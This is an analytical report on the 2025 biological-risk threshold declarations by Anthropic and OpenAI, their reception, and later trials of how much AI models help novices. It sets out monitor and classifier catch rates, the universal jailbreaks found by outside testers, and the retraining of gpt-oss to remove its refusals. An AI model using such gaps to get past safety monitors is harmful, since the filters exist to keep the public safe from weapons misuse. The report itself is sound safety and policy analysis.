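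### The safeguards OpenAI activated

The High rating changed OpenAI's argument for releasing the product. As *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, points out, OpenAI was for the first time claiming that a system was safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI described these protections:

- training the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and to withhold detailed, actionable help on research with both peaceful and harmful uses
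- a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, followed by a reasoning model that judges whether each response is safe to show
- automated and human review of conversations, with bans for offenders and possible reports to law enforcement in extreme cases
- a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods of defeating the safeguards, and a team to fix them
- security controls against theft of the model's weights

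The automated monitors checked all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and its final answer. OpenAI also designed the safeguards to stop experts from getting help with known biological threats, although the High threshold concerns only novices. The classifier and the categories behind it dealt with biology, even though the rating also covers chemical weapons.

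In June, Heidecke had told Axios that 99% accuracy would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". In July, the layers fell well short of that, at least on difficult tests. Training alone produced safe responses to 88% of the challenging prompts that biosafety specialists wrote. The classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a hard set of examples. If the layers failed independently, about 2% of such attempts would get past all of them (12% get past the training, and the monitors together miss about 20% of those). But one technique may defeat several layers at once, and OpenAI tested each layer on a different set, so the real figure could be quite different.

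To cover the remaining gap, OpenAI relied on having time to detect and ban users, since it expected a harmful project to require weeks or months of persistent questions. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* expresses doubt that bans will work, since people can open several accounts. OpenAI said it had measures against repeat offenders but did not report how well they worked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours but judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

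OpenAI also tested whether the agent, with its safeguards in place, could give novices dangerous help. Participants, most of them contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology, took two 60-minute quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and one with the agent available. Average scores were 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other. OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

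The published margins of error don't rule out a gain smaller than the one OpenAI designed the study to detect, which corresponds to roughly 14 points on the first quiz. The difference on that quiz was 5.8 points, and combining the two margins gives a range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15, so a real gain of 10 points would be compatible with the result. The test also has little bearing on whether the agent belonged in the High category, because a low score with the safeguards on could mean either that the model lacked the knowledge to help or that the safeguards stopped it from helping.

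About 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged in the hard set was harmless, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes block safe uses. It planned a less restricted version for vetted biologists. OpenAI's willingness to block some safe uses is only modest evidence of what it believed about the agent, because it had already been running early versions of the safeguards on o3.

Security is even harder to use as evidence. Anthropic had described specific controls on access to Claude's weights, whereas OpenAI's card described its security only briefly and in general terms. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that it was unclear whether OpenAI was claiming to have met its own High security standard, and that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

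### What the rating implied about o3

Outsiders could conclude from the system card that OpenAI had not ruled out High capability in biology, had placed the agent below Critical, and thought safeguards were now necessary. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. Readers could not check whether the agent had crossed the indicative thresholds in OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI compared its biology scores with those of human experts and earlier models but not with the thresholds.

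Readers also depended on OpenAI's summary of the outside testing. For a later model, SecureBio published its own account, *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and posted a full technical report with all the benchmark scores on its website. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had more access than the public, including to the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors and the text of its policies. That access helped it find ways around the safeguards, but finding them does not establish what a novice could do without the safeguards.

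The rating made OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High look less secure. If the agent might have been High and was at o3's level on many biology tasks, o3 could not have been far below the threshold. OpenAI wrote that its previous models were on the cusp of reaching it. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* argues that OpenAI had never ruled out dangerous capabilities in o3. It notes that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and that OpenAI never explained why it thought o3 gave novices no meaningful uplift.

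The agent's tools may explain the higher rating, although deep research could already search and combine many sources in February, and OpenAI rated it only Medium on its old four-level scale. That comparison is inconclusive because the agent had more tools and deep research ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI may also have become more cautious between April and July, and o3 might have received the High label under the July standard.

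OpenAI judged o3 and ChatGPT agent three months apart, under a framework with no fixed rule for unsettled cases. A customer who saw that only the agent was rated High could reasonably infer that OpenAI was treating it with more caution, but not that it was much more dangerous than o3. The difference between Anthropic's labels for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was easier to interpret because Anthropic had judged both models on the same day under one rule.

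## How the 2025 declarations were received

Readers of the two system cards could see that Anthropic and OpenAI were unsure whether their models had crossed the threshold. People who hadn't read them could learn this only from news coverage, commentary, official reports and public statements by the companies' staff.

### What the press did with the hedges

Perrigo covered the release of Opus 4 for TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* and interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. The day after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Nolan (2025) wrote about it for Fortune in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*. Semafor's short item *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) followed four days later. All three used some cautious language, but they differed in how clearly and where they stated the companies' doubt.

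| Report | Early description of the danger | Where the company's doubt appears |
|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | New models "might be capable" of helping terrorists make bioweapons | Sixth and seventh paragraphs, stated outright |
| Nolan, Fortune | The agent "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices | Fourth to sixth paragraphs, mostly through OpenAI staff |
| Semafor | The agent "might raise the risk of bioterror" | Only in words such as "might" and "treating" |

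Kaplan made two statements to TIME that leave different impressions. He first described someone trying to synthesise a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Three paragraphs later he said that Anthropic was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", only that the model was close enough that the company could not rule it out. The statements are compatible, but the first is more memorable and also ambiguous. It could mean that Anthropic's modelling gave evidence that such an attempt would succeed, or only that the modelling had not ruled out success.

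Kaplan's examples in TIME also gave details about Anthropic's worries that the company withheld from its official report. He named two kinds of virus and explained that the filters were aimed at weapons that could cause a pandemic, not at every weapon that could kill.

Readers of Perrigo's article learned less about the tests. Kaplan said that in trials with novices, Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models. Perrigo did not report that the planning trial's result fell within the range Anthropic had defined as acceptable. Perrigo also attributed the stricter protections to the model's performance, although Anthropic had decided on them before it finished testing.

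Fortune's headline said that the agent "has the ability to aid" bioweapon development, which OpenAI had not claimed. The error probably came from treating the definition of High as a description of the agent, as Nolan did in the article's second paragraph after reporting that OpenAI had classified the agent as High. That would be correct if the declaration were affirmative, but OpenAI's was precautionary, meaning that the company was treating the agent as if it had the ability. The correct information appears later in the article, where Nolan quoted OpenAI's phrase "precautionary approach" and reported that the company lacked definitive evidence.

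Two OpenAI employees had made this mistake easier. In the system card, OpenAI said it was treating the agent as High, but Boaz Barak and Keren Gu wrote on social media that the company had "classified" it as High. Gu explained that OpenAI uses the category for a model that could significantly lower the barriers to misuse, even if the risk is uncertain. The framework defines High by what a model can do and does not mention uncertainty. By Gu's definition, a model that OpenAI could not show to be below the threshold might simply be High, and OpenAI would not need to describe itself as only treating the model as High.

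Semafor quoted OpenAI's phrase about helping a novice "to create severe biological harm" but left out OpenAI's admission, in the same sentence of the system card, that it has no definitive evidence of this. That admission explains the word "treating", which Semafor kept. Semafor also gave "designing a virus" as an example of the danger, but designing new threats belongs to the Critical level, which OpenAI had said the agent did not reach.

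### Praise for acting without proof

Some biosecurity specialists approved of OpenAI's decision to act without proof. Nikki Teran is a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised OpenAI for rating the agent High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and recommended that other developers do the same. Teran reported OpenAI's hedge accurately, writing that the company believed there was a risk that the agent could help novices, rather than that it had established this.

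The praise was for OpenAI's decision and its openness, and added no evidence about what the agent could do. Teran reserved judgement on the safeguards. It was still unclear how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers given wider access, and how quickly it would catch a malicious user.

Barak defended the rating, calling the risk "very real". The idea that models offer only what a search engine could find, he wrote, "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today". He also wrote that OpenAI could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without thorough safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

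The cautious claim is enough to justify the safeguards. To justify them, Barak needed only a serious possibility of very great harm, and the system card supports that much.

The evidence OpenAI published is not strong enough to support the confident claim. Barak argued that the materials for biological weapons are easier to get than those for nuclear weapons, so society is protected mainly by the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He said an agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap. OpenAI's outside experts agreed that the agent knew a great deal, but they expected novices to lack the practical skills, which Barak had also named as a barrier.

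### Did Anthropic keep its promise about ASL-4?

Anthropic's critics focused less on whether Opus 4 was dangerous than on whether the company had followed its own rules. In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 was released, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had abandoned this commitment, because it had not defined ASL-4 even though it was now treating a model as ASL-3 and claiming to have ruled out the need for ASL-4.

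An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After he published his article, the company added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. In an online discussion of the article, an Anthropic employee called the accusation false, saying the company had specified the thresholds and tested Opus 4 against them before release.

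Lovely answered that the 2023 promise had covered more than thresholds. Anthropic had also promised that, before it trained an ASL-3 model, it would define "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4. For weapons, the policy in force in May 2025 still left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update.

Much of this disagreement is over the meaning of "define". By May 2025 Anthropic had described the abilities that would call for ASL-4, run tests for them, and reported the results in the system card. But it had not set out the tests in its policy beforehand, which it had once promised to do, and it had not specified the safeguards. So the employee was right that Anthropic had something to measure Opus 4 against, and Lovely was also right that it had dropped part of the promise.

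The finding that Opus 4 was below ASL-4 depends on the model's abilities, so the missing safeguards do not undermine it. The lack of an advance definition of the tests matters more. If a company publishes its tests only alongside the results, outsiders cannot check that it chose the tests, and decided which scores would count as worrying, before it knew how the model had done.

In a marked-up comparison of the two versions of its policy, Anthropic had stated in 2024 that it would no longer keep the commitment. But the main list of revisions on its website did not mention this, and Lovely found the comparison so late that he had to amend his article. The terminology confused even people who followed the subject closely. The employee listed a threshold for automated AI research as ASL-4, and Lovely pointed out that it required only ASL-3 security.

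One reader of the article suggested that Anthropic might not have technically broken its promise, which applied once the company reached ASL-3, because it said it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. This question could arise only because the declaration was precautionary. Anthropic did not use this defence in the replies that Lovely reported. The defence would have been weak, because the 2023 text set the deadline at the point in training when a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, which need not mean a settled finding. Still, by saying that a model is only being "treated as" having crossed a threshold, a company might accept the safeguards that come with the threshold but not the other obligations it had attached to reaching it.

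Lovely blurred the same distinction when he wrote in his subtitle that Anthropic had released "a model it classified as risky". Further down, he accurately reported that the company had not decided how to classify it.

### The security standard that changed on 14 May

Critics also objected that Anthropic had made ASL-3 easier to meet shortly before activating it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, the company stopped requiring the standard to protect against theft by employees with any access to "systems that process model weights", whom it now counted as sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that theft of the weights contributes little to the danger covered by the CBRN-3 threshold, which is that amateurs could build weapons.

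The critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access, and that it could be a large share of the technical staff. The exclusion might also weaken the defence against outsiders. Criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own employees may also struggle to stop these groups. Lovely thought this was a more significant retreat than the one over ASL-4.

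The timing also raised suspicion, because Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company concluded it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. If its controls met only the narrower standard, it might have breached its policy before 14 May. The critic who made this argument also listed innocent explanations. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the older standard, or it might have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after the change. Outsiders could not verify whether the company had complied.

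The change also made the ASL-3 label weaker evidence of the burdens Anthropic was prepared to accept. Anthropic wrote the standard, judged whether it had met it and could revise it, so the label shows only that the company met the standard as it stood on 22 May. The individual controls it described, such as requiring a second person's approval for access to the weights, are better evidence because a change in the standard does not affect them.

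The critic doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4 had crossed the threshold, and he considered OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed it. His criticism implied that developers were declaring too little, not that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. He also thought other companies' safety policies were mostly worse than Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a later development in the argument about changeable promises. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic committed itself to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do, but turned some of its other commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

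### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Others thought the developers were declaring too much. In the discussion of the security change, one commenter called safety frameworks public relations meant to make a company look responsible and its newest model look powerful. The critic of the change replied that Anthropic's employees did not see their policy that way, though he agreed that it was mostly toothless wherever its criteria were subjective. The commenter answered that a policy can work as publicity even if no one intends it to.

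The best-known accusations concerned Anthropic's warnings in general, not the Opus 4 declaration. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company on social media of spreading fear to obtain regulation that would suit it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that the company had no interest in harming start-ups because they were among its most important customers, and that the Californian law it supported exempted smaller companies. In November, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate openly available models out of existence.

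These accusations combine two different motives. A company has reason to overstate what its model can do if it wants to advertise the model, and to describe a danger that its rivals' products share if it wants regulation. The declaration for Opus 4 was hedged and came with inconvenient filters, so it fits neither motive especially well. But the hedges do not refute the accusations, because a hedged statement can still produce an alarming headline, as OpenAI's did in Fortune.

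One blogger argued that OpenAI's declaration answered the charge that Anthropic was paranoid or had something to sell, because a sceptic could not plausibly believe the same of OpenAI. The argument has some force, since the two companies compete and OpenAI had less of a reputation for caution to protect. It would be stronger if the companies had judged independently, but by July OpenAI had seen Anthropic release a model under similar protections without obvious commercial damage, which made it less risky to follow.

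The answers to Sacks and LeCun could not settle whether Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent could help a novice, because whether a warning is true doesn't depend on whether the company profits from it or sincerely believes it.

### How official reports used the declarations

In June 2025 a working group convened by California's governor published its advice on regulating advanced AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group wrote that the evidence of CBRN risks from novices had grown since its March draft, citing the developers' own reports. It accurately quoted OpenAI as describing its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices.

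Bommasani and colleagues misstated Anthropic's reason for adding safeguards to Opus 4. Their report says the company did so because "it could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which literally means that the safeguards might have been unnecessary. Anthropic did think that was possible, but it added them because it could not rule out that they *were* needed. The report's next paragraph drops the uncertainty and says the model had "demonstrated" CBRN-related capabilities similar to those OpenAI had described. A press account of the report then applied the warning to the "Claude 4 models", which would include Sonnet 4, the model that Anthropic had cleared.

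The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for California's legislators, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the recommendations in the working group's report. Anthropic's declaration thus became part of the evidence behind a law that Anthropic supported, the kind of sequence Sacks complained about. However, the declaration strengthened a case that was already being made. The governor had set up the group after vetoing an earlier bill in September 2024, and the group had published its draft two months before the declaration.

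The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of independent experts wrote for governments, handled the distinction better. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, said that companies had added safeguards after testing "could not rule out the possibility" that their models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report itself used similar language and quoted OpenAI's remark about the lack of definitive evidence.

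ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarised the report for its members. Its article quoted the experts' statement that AI can lower the barriers of expertise, then explained that developers had added safeguards to prevent this kind of abuse. That passage omitted the companies' uncertainty about whether the safeguards were necessary.

The experts described Anthropic's doubt more carefully than the trial behind it. They wrote that models without safeguards had provided "substantial assistance" in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, and cited the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic had placed that result within its acceptable range, though close to the limit. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, and the experts discounted them partly because their samples were small, although the Opus 4 trial was small too.

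## What outside reviews and a laboratory trial say about novice uplift

Neither the developers' critics nor their defenders had measured whether a novice could do more with one of these models than without it. By 2026, outsiders had examined the companies' published tests and run their own experiments to investigate this.

### Epoch AI's review of the companies' tests

Three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological testing of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. They found no published results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic had reported the most tests, with ten for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

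Many of these tests were benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. On most public benchmarks, models had gone from scoring below human experts in early 2023 to near-perfect scores. Ho and Berg argued that benchmark scores, like those on Anthropic's rule-out tests, are informative mainly when they are low. They also doubted how realistic some questions were. The benchmark behind OpenAI's protocol-troubleshooting test uses public protocols with errors added, but a real attacker could look up the correct versions.

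Outside reviewers disagreed with Anthropic's claim that the virology benchmark was saturated. The best model, o3, scored 43.8%, about twice the expert average but far from perfect. The benchmark could therefore still separate stronger models from weaker ones, although it could not show whether a novice could use a model's advice.

Ho and Berg could not interpret most of the other tests because the companies had described them in too little detail. Their main example was the 5× cut-off in Anthropic's planning trial. The control group scored 25%, so the assisted group would have needed 125% to reach the cut-off, and Anthropic had not stated whether scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg also guessed that the undefined "raw uplift" of 0.8 meant the gain divided by the assisted group's score. If so, a fivefold uplift gives 0.8 (4 divided by 5), and the two criteria would be the same.

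Anthropic could have cleared this up in a sentence without helping an attacker. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was reasonable but doubted that it explained all the gaps. They could make this criticism partly because Anthropic had published cut-offs, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear ones for their individual tests.

None of the companies' tests measured the physical obstacles that sceptics emphasise, namely hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg were unsure how much these matter, since virologists do not single out manual skill as the main barrier and many people already have access to laboratories. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

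Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's rule required ASL-3 unless tests could show that the model didn't need it, and these tests were too weak to show that. If the rule had required proof of danger, the same evidence would have counted against activating ASL-3.

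### The laboratory trial

Before either declaration, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for tests with clear controls and realistic conditions. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran such a test in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

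The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields and about a third from other sciences or engineering, so most resembled novices as Anthropic and OpenAI define them. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August.

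Participants worked on five tasks that together model how someone might produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

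Participants in the AI group could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters like those on Opus 4 do not explain the results. The trial did not include ChatGPT agent, so it provides only indirect evidence about OpenAI's declaration. That evidence comes from o3, which SecureBio had found roughly as capable as the agent on most biology tasks.

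The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on most of the other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a "positive trend" that was not statistically significant.

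Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Using the same model, they estimated a gain of only 1.32× for the whole core sequence, compared with the nearly 3× that would result if the typical-task gain multiplied over three tasks.

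### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial was much less sensitive than they had planned. They later calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against the large effect they had planned for, but weak evidence against a smaller one.

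The result still surprised experts and skilled forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict it. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

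The surprise changed their view of the danger only slightly. Before seeing the results, they gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards the median was 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered the second survey had not changed their estimate. The group also said that a future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without would raise their estimate to 0.7%, roughly double the original. The increase may be this small partly because their definition of an outbreak included accidents.

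SecureBio and RAND, a US policy research institute, later studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out why the models had helped so little (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The DNA task began with choosing the right pieces from a list, which needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked.

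Twelve people in that group completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. Clumsy laboratory work therefore explains less of the failure than it first seemed. The 41% may overstate novices' laboratory skill, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes. Their findings support the view that the 2025 models were poor guides for novices on this task, but make the trial less reassuring about later models.

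### Why computer-based studies found more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month as the laboratory trial, reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 57 participants worked at computers on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly 3.4 times as high, so novices with models still got about five in six answers wrong.

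| Study and task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues: cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues: overall accuracy, adjusted | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues: questions on human pathogens, average score | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| Zhang and colleagues: long-form virology, average score | 0.582 | 0.534 |

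Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions, so the results for those tests depend on a few individuals. Using models did not improve scores on long-form virology, the type of test on which Opus 4 had scored above Anthropic's rule-in line. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because they had given both groups the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain. If their explanation is right, much of the models' value to novices was in finding the right source, which was also ChatGPT agent's clearest advantage over o3.

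The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results that seem to contradict the laboratory trial more directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* ranks models above PhD-level experts at writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely with AI as with the internet alone to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. It also said that novices with AI "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks".

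The protocol result concerns written work, and Zhang and colleagues also found large gains there, as Anthropic had in its planning trial. The claim about laboratory success is compatible with Hong and colleagues' results. More than two-thirds of their AI group succeeded at cell culture, but more than half of the people without AI did too, so success alone does not show uplift.

The studies therefore disagree less than they appear to from their headline figures. Models in 2025 helped novices a good deal with questions and plans, and probably somewhat with individual laboratory steps. Nobody showed that they helped novices finish a demanding sequence of laboratory work.

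### Whether the 2025 thresholds can be checked

Even a much larger trial could not have settled whether Opus 4 met Anthropic's threshold, because the company did not say how much help counts as "significantly" assisting someone. OpenAI's word "meaningful" has the same problem, and Hong and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed standard for it. Readers could therefore disagree about whether a 1.4× gain is significant.

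Neither company said whether to judge uplift as a ratio or as a number of additional people who succeed. If a model raises novices' success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, the uplift is fivefold, but only four more people in every 100,000 succeed. A rise from 20% to 40% is a twofold uplift and adds 20,000 successful people per 100,000.

The trial also differs from the kind of attack that the thresholds describe. The researchers supplied a working laboratory, simplified some steps and never required participants to carry out a complete project, so a real attacker would have to do much more. However, participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas Anthropic assumed attackers with funding and up to a year. Many also made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable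 estimate of the worst case.

Whether the declarations were false alarms depends on how people read them. Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4. A result from February 2026 cannot show that the company could have ruled it out in May 2025, and Ho and Berg, who looked at the evidence available at the time, agreed that the company could not. But anyone who took Anthropic to mean that Opus 4 would let many novices produce viruses should now think this less likely.

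Trials like this one are also too slow to guide a release. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published reflections by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if the results are worrying. This works only for models that a company can still control after release. He also recommends developing safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good filters take months to build. A sceptic about uplift could accept this reason for precaution.

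The people who check the companies' claims are not fully independent of the companies. Anthropic co-sponsored the laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which left less room for influence. The UK has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is contributing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

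## How the labels were applied to later models and then revised

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4, it said it might remove them if further testing showed the model did not need them. It does not appear to have published such a result, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have moved any model to a lower biology category. Both companies kept applying their labels to new models, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy behind its labels.

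### Labels that stayed in place

The table gives the biology category of the main releases between ChatGPT agent and the rewrite.

| Model | Release | Category | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3 | Precaution, as for Opus 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Below High | Did not reach High even after hostile retraining |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | August 2025 | Treated as High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
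| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 | Results of pre-release testing |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | Only limited CBRN risk in testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 | "Demonstrated capabilities" |
| Later GPT-5 models | From late 2025 | Treated as High | Same treatment as GPT-5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | High levels of biology and chemistry knowledge |

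Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 the same ASL-3 label as Opus 4 without much new evidence. Its policy required a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither condition. The company still ran some automated tests, mainly to confirm that the model was below ASL-4, but it ran no trials with people. On the two virology tasks that had raised concern about Opus 4, the new model did slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. These tests could not have shown that ASL-3 was unnecessary, so readers could learn almost nothing from the label that they had not already learned from Opus 4.

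Anthropic gave a firmer-sounding reason for Opus 4.5, writing in November that it had applied ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". This wording probably doesn't mean that the company had settled whether the model crossed the threshold, though a reader could take it that way. Three months later, Anthropic described "substantial uncertainty" about whether its models had definitively passed the thresholds they had approached, and called its safeguards in such cases precautionary.

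In 2025, Anthropic still applied the ASL-3 label to only some of its models. It kept the small Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 and did not move Sonnet 4 up to ASL-3. In February 2026, Sonnet 4 was still the most capable model the company ran without ASL-3 protections.

Removing a label is harder than applying one. Anthropic could have taken the protections off Opus 4 only by making the case it had failed to make in May 2025, using tests that its models were increasingly passing. The results of a laboratory trial that might have helped did not come out until Opus 4 had several successors. By then the filters were built and running, so keeping them took little effort, while removing them by mistake could have been disastrous. Anthropic returned to the question in its first Risk Report, in a passage that begins with the launch of Opus 4. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, a commentary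 on that passage, lists its subjects, which are largely the same doubts as in May 2025 and include tacit knowledge, the characteristics of attackers, and the relation between stand-in tasks and dangerous real ones.

### gpt-oss and the claim to be below the threshold

On 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download and retrain them. OpenAI cannot filter what people do with their own copies, ban users or recall the models, so it could not rely on the safeguards it had built for ChatGPT agent. It had to argue that the models lacked the dangerous ability and that an attacker could not easily add it.

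OpenAI tested this by doing what an attacker might do. It first found that the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b fell below the indicative thresholds for High in all three tracked categories. Its researchers then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They trained away its refusals and, for biology, trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, giving it a web browser and rewarding good answers. They trained another version on hacking exercises.

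The researchers compared the retrained versions of gpt-oss with o3 and with other developers' open-weight models. The retrained versions did worse than o3. They might have added slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models, but existing open-weight models came close to them on most tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

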